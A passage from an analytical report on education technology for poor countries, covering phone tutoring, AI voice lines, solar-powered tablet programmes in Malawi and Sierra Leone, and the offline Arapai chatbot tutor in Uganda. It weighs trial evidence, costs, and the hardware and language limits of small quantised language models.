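All these results come from families who had given a phone number. In Sierra Leone, 27% of households had no mobile phone before the pandemic, and these were probably among the poorest. Deaf children can't use voice lessons.

Pupils usually gave a parent's number and occasionally a neighbour's. When the researchers asked who helped the child learn at home, 53% of families named the mother and 17% the father. The helper may not control the phone, and a father may take the family's only one to work. Crawfurd and colleagues list shared phones, poor signal and bad timing among the likely reasons for missed calls. In the five-country trials, 70 to 80% of families took part in any given week. Youth Impact says the programme works twice as well when a caregiver joins in, which would put children whose parents work long hours at a disadvantage.

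Language also limits who can take part. Tutors in Nepal worked in more than 12 languages and those in Uganda in three (English, Luganda and Runyankore), while teachers in Kenya were advised to tutor in English.

Among the children whom tutors reached, girls gained as much as boys, and weak pupils as much as strong ones. Angrist and colleagues conclude that the calls worked best where the caregiver had little schooling, but their estimates give no reason to think that the calls help the least educated homes most. Children gained 0.56 of an operation if the caregiver had primary schooling and 0.40 if the caregiver had secondary schooling or more. The remaining children, whose caregivers apparently had no formal schooling, gained 0.29. These gaps could be due to chance.

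### AI on the line

An AI voice line runs speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis in sequence, as ChatFriend in Delhi does, but the pupil's phone carries only sound. Companies often call such services "offline", though only the pupil's end is, because the programs run on servers.

Speech recognition is harder over the phone than it was in Delhi. An ordinary line carries a narrower range of sound than a tablet recording, and there is no hold-to-talk button, so the software has to guess when the child has finished speaking. A child who goes quiet to work out 83 − 45 may seem to have finished. If the software then takes several seconds to reply, the child may think the call has dropped.

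The Ugandan charity Yiya has tested an AI voice line called AirVoice with 100 pupils in two districts, who rang from basic phones to review science and technology lessons. Raters scored 76% of the exchanges as "very accurate", meaning that the software understood the pupil and responded appropriately, and 11% as not accurate, according to Team4Tech's *AI Use Cases* (2025). Dropped calls and noisy homes also interrupted lessons, but more than 90% of the pupils wanted to use AirVoice again. Team4Tech, which trains and funds charities such as Yiya to use AI, reports no test scores. It also gives no accuracy figures by language, which would matter because many of Yiya's pupils speak Leb-lango and struggle with English.

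Youth Impact has given AI the smaller job of testing children after teachers tutor them by phone. In the Indian state of Karnataka, more than 50,000 teachers have tutored by phone in a single school year, in six-week cycles that end with a call to test each child. Youth Impact's *Presenting Our AI Work at the AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) describes a pilot in which AI made these test calls to about 500 households. Using AI for the calls could cut teachers' work per cycle by about a fifth. Most households answered, but the software had trouble understanding Kannada, the state's main language, and younger children's voices. Televisions and background talk made this worse.

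The team now lets parents help with responses when needed. That may be the only way to get an answer from a seven-year-old whom the software can't understand. But if a parent supplies the answer instead of repeating what the child said, the child's progress will look better than it is. The team is comparing the AI's ratings with those of human testers.

Other services are less like tutoring. Viamo, a company that runs toll-free information lines, lets callers ask an AI questions in their own language. A learning system for basic phones has begun a pilot in Rwanda (Africanews, 2026). On a line that only answers questions, callers must decide what to learn next, whereas in ConnectEd the tutor decides.

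### What a minute costs, and what trials exist

The human programme costs 11 dollars per child for eight 20-minute calls, or about 7 cents a minute, including airtime and texts. If families take only three-quarters of the calls, it costs about 9 cents a minute. To beat that price, an AI line must cover airtime and three programs for less. Team4Tech gives no price per minute for AirVoice, but Yiya has worked with phone companies to subsidise calls and has looked for cheaper AI models, so cost was evidently a concern even with 100 pupils.

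AI could save on scheduling because the software can take many calls at once, at any hour. But part of the 11 dollars pays for a person who keeps ringing pupils. If pupils have to ring in themselves, some will stop, and there may be no tutor to notice.

Neither Yiya nor Youth Impact has reported a randomised trial of what pupils learn from AI calls. *Delivering Foundational Skills, Mentorship, and Agency through Remote Instruction*, a trial due to end in December 2026, covers 2,399 children in Afghanistan, where girls' access to school is restricted, but its tutors are human. The closest test of AI is a Tanzanian trial that Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana (2026) registered as *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*. It compares a voice line that uses generative AI with structured voice lessons, but the participants are self-employed adults,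 and the main outcomes are borrowing, financial literacy and business skills.

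## Malawi and Sierra Leone: offline tablets charged by solar power

Malawi's government is bringing everything a lesson needs into the school, including the electricity, whereas phone lessons rely on equipment that families already own. Its programme, BEFIT (Building Education Foundations through Innovation and Technology), is for Standards 1 to 4, the first four grades of primary school. Pupils practise reading and arithmetic in Chichewa, the national language, on tablets that work without grid power or internet.

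The British charity onebillion makes the software, onecourse. The non-profit organisation Imagine Worldwide raises money, studies the results and helps Malawi's education ministry run the programme. It also works with the governments of Sierra Leone and Tanzania. Imagine Worldwide's *BEFIT Project General Overview* (2025) reports that only 19% of children aged 7 to 14 in Malawi can read at a basic level and 13% have basic number skills.

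### The lesson and the equipment

At Linthipe Primary School, BEFIT lessons start at nine in the morning. Mundo Negro's *Más allá de la tecnología* (2026) reports that pupils queue to wash their hands and leave their shoes outside, a rule in every BEFIT school. Each child then works alone on a tablet. These lessons are in addition to the teachers' usual reading and mathematics lessons.

An average of five pupils use each tablet in turn. Imagine Worldwide says each pupil gets an hour a day, but International Education News' *Bringing a tablet-based foundational learning program to all the primary schools* (2025) gives a target of 150 minutes a week, or 30 minutes a day. At 30 minutes each, five pupils use a tablet for a total of two and a half hours a day. A school has roughly 100 tablets, enough for one large class at a time, so a class that starts late also delays the next one.

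Most of these schools have no electricity, so the programme installs solar panels on the roof. The panels charge a bank of lithium batteries, which recharges the tablets overnight in a locked cabinet. A small tablet's battery holds about 20 watt-hours, so charging 100 tablets from empty takes 2 kilowatt-hours, or perhaps 2.5 after losses. One or two ordinary rooftop panels, with a combined output of half a kilowatt, can produce that in five hours of strong sun. A school needs extra panels or a larger battery bank to get through cloudy weeks. In Peru, solar panels proved too weak in regions with long rainy seasons.

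The adult in the room hands out the tablets, keeps order and helps children who get stuck. Joe Wolf, Imagine's co-chief executive, says in International Education News' *Scaling and Adapting Tablet-Based Supplemental Learning in Malawi, Sierra Leone, and Tanzania* that this adult could be a volunteer instead of a teacher. At Chitiwiri primary school, local people help pupils learn to use the devices. Wolf argues that Malawi, with over 100 pupils per teacher, can't train or hire enough teachers to change that ratio soon, but a child uses a tablet the same way however many schools join. He also says that many teachers welcome the period as a short break.

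### How the software adapts

The tablets run adaptive software, not a chatbot. A digital character called Alefa guides the child through lessons in Chichewa, and the software identifies the child's level and adjusts the difficulty, according to *BEFIT (Building Education Foundations through Innovation and Technology)* from Malawi's Ministry of Education. A child who doesn't know the alphabet might therefore match letters to sounds while a classmate reads a short story.

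Unlike a language model, onecourse can't answer a child's question, but it also can't make up a wrong explanation. It runs on a cheap tablet and speaks its instructions, so it suits children who can't yet read. But pupils with impaired hearing depend on a teacher to translate the instructions into sign language, the Malawian newspaper The Nation reports.

A school needs a connection only to receive software updates and send out data. The charity updates the software every year. Where there is no internet, somebody has to bring the update to the school or take the tablets to a place with a connection, which is a big job with well over 100,000 tablets. Sending data is harder to put off than updates, because Imagine uses the data to track equipment and improve the course. Wolf lists data collection in poorly connected areas among the things Imagine is still working on.

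### Randomised trials in Malawi

At least nine randomised trials have tested onebillion's software, and all found gains in literacy or numeracy, according to Imagine Worldwide's *Summary of Research on onebillion's Learning Software* (2023). Imagine ran five of the trials itself.

University of Nottingham researchers ran the early trials in Malawi, which lasted 8 and 14 weeks. In the first, they randomly assigned 318 pupils at one urban school to mathematics software on a tablet, other software on a tablet, or ordinary lessons. The second group let them separate the effect of the mathematics software from the novelty of having a tablet. In Standards 2 and 3, pupils with the mathematics software did clearly better than both other groups. *Malawi's school kids are using tablets to improve their reading and maths*, in The Conversation, reports that girls and boys gained about equally.

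Imagine Worldwide's *Tablet-based Learning for Foundational Literacy and Math* (2020) describes a longer trial that randomly assigned pupils within two schools. Pupils used the tablets for 40 minutes a day over eight months, which gave them about 40% more time in the subject they practised. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the software and the extra time. An extra lesson from a good teacher might also have helped, though few Malawian schools could provide one.

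The longest trial ran from 2019 to 2021, also in two schools. Each school had a centre for 60 pupils, where iPads charged in solar-powered cabinets and teachers took turns supervising. The pandemic closed the schools for seven months, which left 13 months of tablet use. Levesque, Bardack and colleagues found significant gains in both subjects, larger than in the eight-month trial.

| Two-year trial, after 13 months of tablet use | Result compared with pupils who had no tablets |
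|---|---|
| Literacy | 4.2 extra months of learning |
| Mathematics | 3.6 extra months of learning |
| Basic mathematics benchmark | 72% of tablet pupils reached it, more than 1.4 times the comparison share |
| National literacy benchmarks | 50% more children moved up |
| Girls and boys | Girls gained at least as much as boys |

The mathematics result implies that at most about half of the comparison pupils reached the benchmark, a gap of at least 20 percentage points between the two groups. The months of learning are harder to interpret, because a month's progress is small in a school where children learn little in a year. Levesque and colleagues describe the absolute gains in the earlier trials as modest. Four of the five researchers worked for Imagine. With only two schools, the trial is also weak evidence of how well hundreds of other schools would run the programme.

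In the Global Learning XPRIZE, a separate 15-month competition, children in remote Tanzanian villages who were not attending school used tablets with competing learning programs. According to Imagine Worldwide's *Imagine Research Summary* (2024), children using onecourse gained more than those using three of the rival programs, and onecourse's developer, onebillion, was joint winner in 2019.

### Evidence from hundreds of schools

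Wolf says that pupils who spend more minutes on the tablets consistently learn more. But schools that run every session on time may also be better in other ways, so this pattern could overstate the effect of extra minutes. A randomised trial of BEFIT is now testing that effect. Gray-Lobe and colleagues' *Last Mile Education Technology* (2026) describes the design, which began with 348 schools in 11 districts. The researchers randomly assigned 100 schools to 150 minutes a week and 25 to about twice that, while 221 carry on as before. They dropped the other two from the comparison and gave them a grant instead.

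In the plan, the researchers expect the standard schedule to give each pupil about 27 hours of teaching a year. That is less than eleven weeks at 150 minutes a week, so they seem to assume that schools will lose a large share of the sessions.

Even this trial left out some of the schools where the programme would be hardest to run. Schools needed a roof that could hold solar panels, and Imagine had to be able to reach them. Almost a quarter of the 574 schools the researchers picked failed these checks, leaving 441. The most isolated schools and those in the worst repair probably failed more often, and their pupils may have to wait longest for the tablets.

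The researchers planned the first follow-up tests for June 2026 in 250 schools. With 125 tablet schools, they expect to detect an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so they could miss an effect of typical size for a poorer country. The trial runs until January 2028, and the researchers will also test new pupils after Imagine hands management to the government.

Until that trial's results are published, evidence on the expanded programme comes mainly from its own monitoring. Malawi's education minister said the technology was producing "visible results" such as better attendance, according to ITWeb's *Malawi reports e-learning progress*. Head teachers say much the same, but neither they nor the minister compared these schools with similar ones without tablets.

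Imagine Worldwide's *Digital Foundational Learning Program in Sierra Leone* (2024) gives much more detailed figures, for 92 schools in 2023–24. EducAid and Rising Academy Network ran the programme and chose the schools. Testers assessed randomly picked pupils at the start and end, usually different children each time, and there was no comparison group. Scores rose in every group, but ordinary lessons would have raised them somewhat even without tablets.

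Before the programme began in most schools, pupils in each grade scored a few points higher than those in the grade below. This gap roughly matches a normal year's progress.

| Schools | Time with tablets | Literacy score, start | Literacy score, end | Gain | Average step between grades at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EducAid (27) | Two or three terms | 24.4% | 30.5% | 6.1 points | 3.7 points |
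| Rising, September group (25) | Three terms | 23.0% | 30.9% | 7.9 points | 4.4 points |
| Rising, January group (40) | Two terms | 23.2% | 28.5% | 5.3 points | 5.6 points |

By this estimate, pupils in the first two groups progressed about 1.7 times as fast as usual. The January group made nearly a normal year's progress in two terms. The comparison is crude, since weaker pupils drop out in the higher grades and some schools had already used the tablets for a few months. Still, it suggests a real gain in reading, though one much smaller than Imagine's headline figures. For instance, Imagine emphasises in its summary that the share of pupils in the January group who reached an early reading benchmark more than doubled, from 10% to 22%, but that rise also includes ordinary progress.

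Older pupils generally gained more than younger ones. Grade 1 literacy barely improved in the EducAid schools, where the tablet lessons were in English and most children spoke Themne or Krio at home. Boys in those schools started ahead of girls in reading, but the gap was no longer statistically significant by July.

### One tablet each, one between two, or a projector

Sharing tablets would be the easiest way to cut costs if pupils still learned as much. The development charity VSO tested this in Pujehun, one of Sierra Leone's poorest districts. Working with the research organisation EdTech Hub, it ran onecourse in 24 schools, with five sessions a week for 12 weeks. Some schools gave each pupil a tablet, some had two pupils share one, and some projected the lesson for the whole class.

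The study was quasi-experimental, meaning the researchers did not assign schools to the programme at random. They compared how much scores rose in schools with and without the programme. This accounts for differences in starting scores, but it assumes that both groups would have improved at the same rate without the programme.

The first two columns of figures in the table come from VSO's *Building Foundational Learning Through Technology in Sierra Leone*. The study was also meant to compare the cost per child, but VSO's summary gives no cost figures, so the last column is an illustrative estimate. It assumes 120-dollar tablets, a 600-dollar projector set, five classes of 60 taking turns each day and five years of use. It leaves out solar power, storage, training and repairs.

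| Format | Literacy gain | Numeracy gain | Equipment cost per child a year (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tablet each | 1.97 SD | 1.48 SD | $4.80 |
| One tablet between two | 1.82 SD | 1.61 SD | $2.40 |
| Projector for the class | 2.44 SD | 1.26 SD | $0.40 |

These gains are more than ten times the usual effect of an education programme, but the two are not comparable. Pupils began with an average literacy score of 5 out of 62, and scores were bunched so close to zero that even a modest rise in points is very large in standard deviations. VSO also describes the gains as running from the start of the study to the end, which suggests that they include what pupils would have learned anyway.

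The differences between the three formats were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that pupils learn as much when they share a tablet, because each format had only a handful of schools and many did not keep to it. As attendance and enrolment rose, some schools assigned one tablet per pupil had pupils share, while some schools assigned to sharing let pupils work alone. In numeracy, 47 of the 212 pupils got full marks at the end, so the test could not measure any further progress they had made.

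Classes that shared the same projected lesson gained about as much as pupils who each worked at their own level. If this result holds up in a larger study, it raises doubts about how much the adaptive part of the software contributes. Regular, well-organised practice in both subjects may account for much of the benefit. The full paper, *Assessing different implementation modalities of an EdTech intervention for lower‐primary learners* (2026), calls for closer study of which personalised features help and warns that such software may be less cost-effective than other ways of fitting teaching to the pupil.

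The strongest argument for individual tablets is that the pupils who started lowest in literacy improved most with a tablet each, while stronger pupils did better with the projector. A child who doesn't know the letters can't follow a lesson pitched at the middle of the class. A ministry that chose the projector to save money might therefore raise the average without helping the pupils who are furthest behind.

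Tablets may also have helped girls. In schools without the programme, boys' lead in numeracy widened during the year, while in programme schools girls and boys did equally well. But teachers told the researchers that boys were quicker than girls to learn to use the tablets.

Pairing pupils on tablets saves less in Malawi than it would in a school where each tablet serves one child, because five pupils already use each tablet in turn. On the assumptions above, pairing would save about 2.40 dollars per child a year, and most of the solar equipment, storage and training would still be needed. Pairing might be more useful for fitting in more sessions, since the same tablets could serve twice as many pupils at once.

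### What it costs, and who replaces the tablets

Imagine Worldwide says the programme costs under 7 dollars per child a year, with the price of the equipment spread over its useful life. Wolf says costs have fallen by about 75% in five years and could drop below 5 dollars. A gain of 0.10 SD for 7 dollars would mean about 1.8 learning-adjusted years of schooling per 100 dollars. That is about half the figure for phone tutoring across its five-country trials, and almost double the result with Kenya's smaller gain.

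Donors currently pay for most of the programme. For the first phase, Imagine Worldwide raised 20 million dollars and the Global Partnership for Education, an international fund for schools in poorer countries, gave 15 million, according to Imagine's *BEFIT Project General Overview* (2023). Another 30.4 million followed for the second year and part of the third, half from the partnership and the World Bank and half from private donors. onebillion charges nothing for the software licence. The education ministry owns the programme, but Imagine manages the second grant, so the government shares control of the budget with an outside organisation.

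An earlier programme, Unlocking Talent, tested the software in 250 schools between 2014 and 2023. KfW Development Bank's *E-learning for primary school pupils in Malawi* lists 16 million euros from Germany and Norway for the programme's second phase, to build up to 178 learning centres and buy solar cells and tablets for up to 156,000 pupils. That is about 100 euros per pupil. BEFIT mostly equips schools as they are, which is probably one reason it costs less.

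Donors are due to cover the equipment for the first six years, after which the government is to pay the running costs. Imagine Worldwide estimates these at under 3 dollars per child a year, down from under 5 dollars in its *BEFIT Project General Overview* (2024). For 3.8 million children, that would come to under 11.4 million dollars a year.

Three dollars per child a year probably would not also cover new tablets. A 120-dollar tablet shared by five children would have to last eight years to cost that little, and this leaves nothing for repairs, training or solar batteries. Cheaper tablets would help, but Imagine's overview does not say how many years of use its figures are based on.

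At five pupils per tablet, a national programme needs 760,000 tablets. If they wore out as slowly as Peru's laptops, at about 6% a year, the ministry would have to buy some 46,000 replacements a year. If it replaced every tablet after five years, it would need 152,000 a year, nearly as many as BEFIT has handed out so far.

The programme has prepared for repairs better than Peru did. Manufacturers assemble the tablets with screws so that technicians can replace broken parts, and BEFIT has hired local firms to make the cabinets and charging equipment. An education official in Kasungu district said damaged tablets were one of the main problems. The ministry's spokesperson, Lily Kampani, replied in The Nation's *Primary education project boosts literacy in Kasungu* that schools send damaged tablets away for repair and get new ones if technicians can't fix them. The ministry says the solar panels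 should last over 20 years, but lithium batteries usually need replacing after about ten.

### The roll-out in late 2026

By September 2026 BEFIT had distributed 166,000 tablets and reached almost 690,000 pupils, Mundo Negro reports. That is 18% of its goal of 3.8 million children, and only about 90,000 more than Imagine's target for the 2024–25 school year. To meet the goal by 2030, the programme would have to add nearly 800,000 pupils a year.

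The ministry expects to reach all of the country's roughly 6,000 primary schools by 2030, while The Audacious Project, which funds the organisation, gives a goal of over 70% in *Imagine Worldwide* (2025). The lower target looks more realistic, though it would also require much faster growth. Coverage is uneven, and in Kasungu the programme has reached 92 of 394 schools. Crowded classes still strain teachers and equipment in the schools it has reached. The ministry also plans to adapt the tablets for pupils with a wider range of special needs.

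Sierra Leone's programme started later than Malawi's and is smaller. It covers up to six grades because many pupils are older than usual for their class. Imagine signed an agreement with the education ministry in 2023, and the two are also jointly funding a new tablet project, Pekin Tablet, which EdTech Hub expected to start around November 2025. The goal is to reach 217,000 children in 751 schools by the end of 2026, according to Cartier Philanthropy's *Imagine Worldwide*. Imagine Worldwide's *Sierra Leone* gives an undated count of 60,051 children, 204 schools and 8,148 tablets. That is more than seven pupils per tablet, so schools there need either shorter sessions or a longer tablet day than schools in Malawi.

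## Arapai: a chatbot tutor that runs without internet

The tablets in Malawi work offline, but their software can't answer a child's question. Arapai, from Soroti University in Uganda, runs a language model on an ordinary school computer, so it can explain things to pupils offline. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Offline-First LLM Architecture for Adaptive Learning in Low-Connectivity Environments*, first published in March and largely rewritten by November.

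### A lesson on quadratic equations

Arapai so far teaches only quadratic equations, one of about 14 units in Uganda's lower secondary (O-level) mathematics course. A diagnostic test finds which of six subtopics the pupil needs to work on. The language model explains the method with a worked example, and the pupil then practises questions from a bank of 90.

A separate program marks the answers reliably by fixed rules. A few lines of code can check exactly that the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 has the solutions 2 and 3, whereas a small language model sometimes accepts a wrong answer. The model still writes the explanations, though, and nobody checks those for errors such as a misplaced minus sign.

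Arapai counts a subtopic as mastered when a pupil scores at least 70%. This rule is more reliable when the score is based on more questions. On a ten-question check, for example, a pupil who can solve half of such problems would pass about one time in six, and a pupil who can solve 80% would fail about one time in eight. Arapai stores progress on the computer itself, so pupils in a shared lab may have to return to the same machine unless the school can synchronise the records.

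The installer is 1.5 gigabytes (GB), small enough for a USB stick or memory card. Arapai runs on Windows computers and doesn't need a graphics processor. It uses Gemma 2B, a language model that Google released in 2024, in a version that takes up 1.1 GB. Walusimbi and colleagues report that the chatbot replies in 3.2 seconds on a laptop with an Intel i5 processor. They have also run the model on a mid-range Android phone with 8 GB of memory, but have not tested a phone version in schools.

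An earlier version of Arapai adjusted to weaker computers by choosing one of three models at startup. A computer with 2 to 3 GB of free memory got TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and one with 8 to 12 GB got Mistral, with 7 billion. Together, the three models would take up more than 5 GB, so the current installer can't contain them all.

Choosing a model this way keeps the tutor running everywhere, but gives schools with the oldest computers the worst tutor. Lamouille, Zorec and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Local Language Models for Social Robots using Edge Devices*, tested 25 small models on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. TinyLlama got 21% right, no better than guessing among four options, and Mistral got 49%.

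### What the testing can't show

The earlier version of the paper reported a pilot with 120 students and 9 instructors from secondary schools and colleges. On a five-point questionnaire, most said they were satisfied, and the lower ratings mainly reflected slow replies. The current version relies on informal comments from about 90 people, including competition judges, lecturers, officials and teachers, who saw Arapai at exhibitions, a university launch event and school visits. Their comments were consistently positive.

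This evidence doesn't show whether pupils learn anything from Arapai, and Walusimbi and colleagues say they have no data on learning. They have not tested pupils before and after using it or compared them with pupils in ordinary lessons. The evidence also can't show whether pupils would keep using it after the first weeks, or whether weaker pupils would gain as much as stronger ones.

People who watch a demonstration are also poorly placed to notice a tutor's mistakes, because a clear, friendly explanation can earn a high mark even when the model often gets facts wrong. In the tests by Lamouille and colleagues, Gemma 3 1B had the best teaching rating, 8.5 out of 10, but scored only 24% on the knowledge test. Another AI model gave the ratings, based on ten questions mostly about gravity, though five human raters ranked a sample of four models in the same order.

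Good scores during practice would not show whether pupils learn from Arapai either. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes a high-school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues. Pupils with an unrestricted chatbot did better than the comparison group while practising, but worse in a later exam without it. A version with teaching safeguards largely avoided this harm. Arapai's diagnostic test and fixed marking might work as similar safeguards, but only a test without the tutor could confirm that.

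The team plans a 12-week randomised trial with at least 200 pupils. With 100 pupils in each of two groups, the trial could reliably detect only gains of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations (SD) or more, so it could easily miss an ordinary gain of about 0.1 SD.

### Fitting a model into a cheap computer

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the computer needs to keep in working memory while the model generates text. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 3 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.5 GB for the weights alone.

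Developers usually release models at 16 bits per parameter, which would make this one 6 GB. Quantisation shrinks a model by rounding its parameters so that each takes fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software divides the parameters into small groups and stores a scale for each group, which lets the 16 values cover that group's range.

A "4-bit" file is somewhat larger than the rule suggests, because it also stores the scales and some parameters keep more bits. Afariogun, Jenrola and Nezami (2026), in *Offline AI Modules*, put the average at 4.85 bits per parameter in a widely used format, or about 1.9 GB for a 3-billion-parameter model. The operating system, the browser and the text of the conversation also need memory, so the earlier version of Arapai required 4 to 6 GB of memory to run a model of this size.

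Model names can mislead buyers about file size. Gemma 4 E2B, one of the best current models for phones, is named for the roughly 2 billion parameters it uses at a time, but it has about 5 billion in total, so its 4-bit file is around 3 GB.

Memory also limits speed. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words (100 tokens make about 75 English words), and for each token the processor has to read nearly all the active weights from memory. A device that reads 10 GB a second can go through a 1.5 GB model fewer than seven times a second, however fast its processor is. Quantisation makes the model smaller, so it also makes replies faster. Afariogun and colleagues measured 6 to 7.5 tokens a second with three 4-bit models on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. On a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer with a graphics processor, Gemma 4 E2B ran at 29 tokens a second with quantisation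 and 11 without.

Before it writes anything, the model has to process the question and any instructions or textbook passages that come with it. The graphics processor helps much more at this stage. With Gemma 4 E2B, the Jetson processed 940 tokens a second and the Raspberry Pi 32. A 300-token textbook passage would delay the first word by about nine seconds on the Pi. Languages such as Yoruba usually need more tokens per word than English, so pupils who use them wait longer on the same machine.

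In a Nigerian health project, Okenla, John and colleagues (2026, *Offline-First Quantized AI*) tested an offline assistant for pregnant women and new mothers on a Samsung phone with 6 GB of memory. With Gemma 4 E2B, the median reply took 14.3 seconds, including more than 8 seconds before the first word appeared. On an emulated phone with 4 GB, a common size for cheap phones, Gemma failed to start. The much smaller Qwen 3.5 0.8B started but had not finished its first full answer with a reference passage after ten minutes.

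### Heat and battery

Writing a reply runs a phone's processor near its limit, and a phone has no fan. When it gets too hot, it slows down. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) had two expensive phones write a long essay 20 times with one-second pauses. The iPhone 16 Pro lost about 40% of its speed within three essays, and the Galaxy S24 Ultra lost about 15% over the whole run. Pupils' pauses to read and think would give a phone time to cool, but many classrooms are much hotter than the 22°C test room. A Raspberry Pi with an add-on AI chip wrote only 7 tokens a second but did not slow down.

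Battery drain depends heavily on the phone. In *MNN-AECS*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran 20 conversations with a small model in under 15 minutes, which used 6% of the battery on a new high-end Xiaomi and 25% on an iPhone 12. The phones drew 8 to 10 watts. At 8 watts, a small tablet with a 20 watt-hour battery would last two and a half hours, the length of Malawi's tablet day, if the model wrote without stopping. If the model were busy a third of that time, it would use about 7 watt-hours in addition to what the screen uses, and a school's solar panels would have to supply the extra power. Huang and colleagues cut energy use by 23% by running the model on fewer processor cores.

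Running a model on the phone uses more of its power than sending the question to a distant server. *EnerInfer* (2026) reports about 1.4 times as much for a text-editing task. A school with a good connection but little electricity might do better with an online tutor.

### How much worse the small models are

Small models appear to do worse than online models on general knowledge. The best of the 25 models that Lamouille and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 1.7B, got 57% on their selection from MMLU. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the cheap online model behind the Delhi chatbot, scored 82% on the full test in 2024, and the best online models are now far stronger. In *The Edge of Equity*, on the Wheeler Institute's blog, the business student Nasreen Begum argues that small models "sacrifice scale, not capability", but these scores don't support that for general knowledge.

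The gap is narrower when the subject is narrow and experts have prepared the material. In a study by Okenla and colleagues, clinicians reviewed 150 of Gemma 4 E2B's answers to questions about pregnancy, newborns and vaccination, and 147 met the standard for acceptance. Narrow subjects suit Arapai, which covers one topic at a time. Adding reference passages does not reliably help. In 74 matched questions, passages clearly improved 11 answers, made 4 worse and left most about the same. *Towards an Efficient, Customizable, and Accessible AI Tutor* (Hevia, Arredondo and Kumar, 2025) found that the smallest models struggled to use long passages from biology course material, especially when some of the text was irrelevant.

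Of the current open models tested here, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 are the strongest for phones and low-cost laptops. Gemma 4 E2B is the better choice for a phone with 6 GB of memory because it keeps better track of a conversation. Okenla and colleagues scored it 3.9 out of 4 for remembering earlier facts, compared with 2.2 for Qwen 3.5 0.8B. The Qwen model was twice as fast, though, and used less than half the memory. A laptop with more memory can run the 4-billion-parameter versions.

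The choice also depends on the pupils' language. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) tested the models on hard questions in eight languages, before and after 4-bit quantisation. Each question had ten options, so guessing would score 10%.

| Correct answers, before → after quantisation | English | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 57% → 52% | 49% → 45% | 36% → 30% | 13% → 14% |
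| Gemma 4 E4B | 66% → 61% | 57% → 53% | 49% → 42% | 23% → 18% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 66% → 66% | 4% → 2% | 30% → 23% | 4% → 2% |

Quantisation usually lowers scores by a few points, with a larger drop in Swahili than in English. But the gap between languages is much larger than this drop and exists before quantisation. The bigger Gemma model scores 16 points lower in Swahili than in English, and 42 points lower in Yoruba. A school that bought enough memory to avoid quantisation would close only a small part of that gap.

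Qwen's scores in Hindi and Yoruba are below chance because it often failed to produce a valid option, so they may understate how well it can chat in those languages. Soualhi also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might otherwise have recovered some of the loss. On average across the models, quantisation lowered scores by 5.6 points in mathematics and 7.5 in chemistry and physics, compared with about 3.7 in law and psychology. The drop in mathematics is a problem for AI tutors because most of them teach it.

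Afariogun and colleagues found almost no loss from quantisation in English, Hausa, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba. Gemma 4 E2B scored 89% before and after. But the task was to sort news articles into four topics, which is far easier than explaining a sum, so Soualhi's results are a better guide for tutoring. Some quantisation methods use sample text, mostly in English, to decide how to round, and adding samples from other languages might help. *Calibrating Beyond English* (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026) tested this and reported results for Swahili, Zulu, Hausa and other languages. None of these studies reports figures for Bengali, Urdu or Nepali.

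Younger pupils would need a tutor they can talk to, but speech recognition adds errors. On a Raspberry Pi 5, the smaller of the two systems that Afariogun and colleagues tested took about three seconds per utterance and got 29% of words wrong in Amharic and 73% in Oromo, which has little training data. *WaxalNet* (2026) covers 19 African languages with systems that keep up with live speech on a single processor thread, but they need 1 to 3.2 GB of memory on top of what the language model uses.

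### A model on each device or one server for the school

A school can run one model on a server in the building instead of putting a model on every device. Pupils reach the server over local Wi-Fi, without internet. The design in *ELEVATE* (2026) includes this option, with a single workstation serving a classroom.

| | Model on each device | One server in the school |
|---|---|---|
| Device the pupil needs | 6 to 8 GB of memory | Anything with a browser and Wi-Fi |
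| Pupils who can ask at once | Everyone with a device | Limited, so pupils queue |
| Power cut | Works until the device's battery runs out | Stops, unless the server and router have a battery |
| Breakdown | One device lost | Whole school loses the tutor |
| Updates | On every device | On one machine |

How long pupils wait depends on the server. With Gemma 4 E2B, a Jetson would need about four seconds for a 100-token reply. If 40 pupils asked at once and it answered them one at a time, the last would wait more than two and a half minutes. If each pupil asked a question every two minutes, a Jetson could keep up with about 30 pupils and a Raspberry Pi with about eight. Software that generates several replies together can let both keep up with more pupils, because each pass through the model's weights then contributes to several replies.

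Shapiro and Lindemann ran a tutor for six business courses at a Canadian university on two local servers with about 128 GB of memory each. Even on these servers, several larger models were too slow for the classroom, so the team kept one with 8 billion parameters. The team also prepared 435 quiz questions that students can practise without the model. It had not measured how many students the servers could handle at peak times or whether students learned more. A school in Uganda would probably have to rely on prepared questions even more.

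Keeping the server running through a power cut need not be expensive. The Jetson draws up to 24 watts and a router perhaps 10, so a 100 watt-hour battery would power both for almost three hours.

If the server, router and battery together cost 1,500 dollars, and a tablet that can run its own model costs 60 dollars more than a basic one, the server is cheaper for any school with more than 25 tablets. The school may need a second server if more than about 30 pupils use it at once. The basic tablets could also stay in use longer, since only the server would have to run newer models.

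Repair is the harder problem. *A Sustainable Remote Access Architecture for Digital Inclusion* (2026) describes a computer lab that uses old TV boxes as screens for one shared server, which drastically reduced how much maintenance each device needed. But the server still needs someone who can fix it, and if repairs took as long as they did in Peru, every pupil in the school would lose the tutor for weeks.

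## Ghana: a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp

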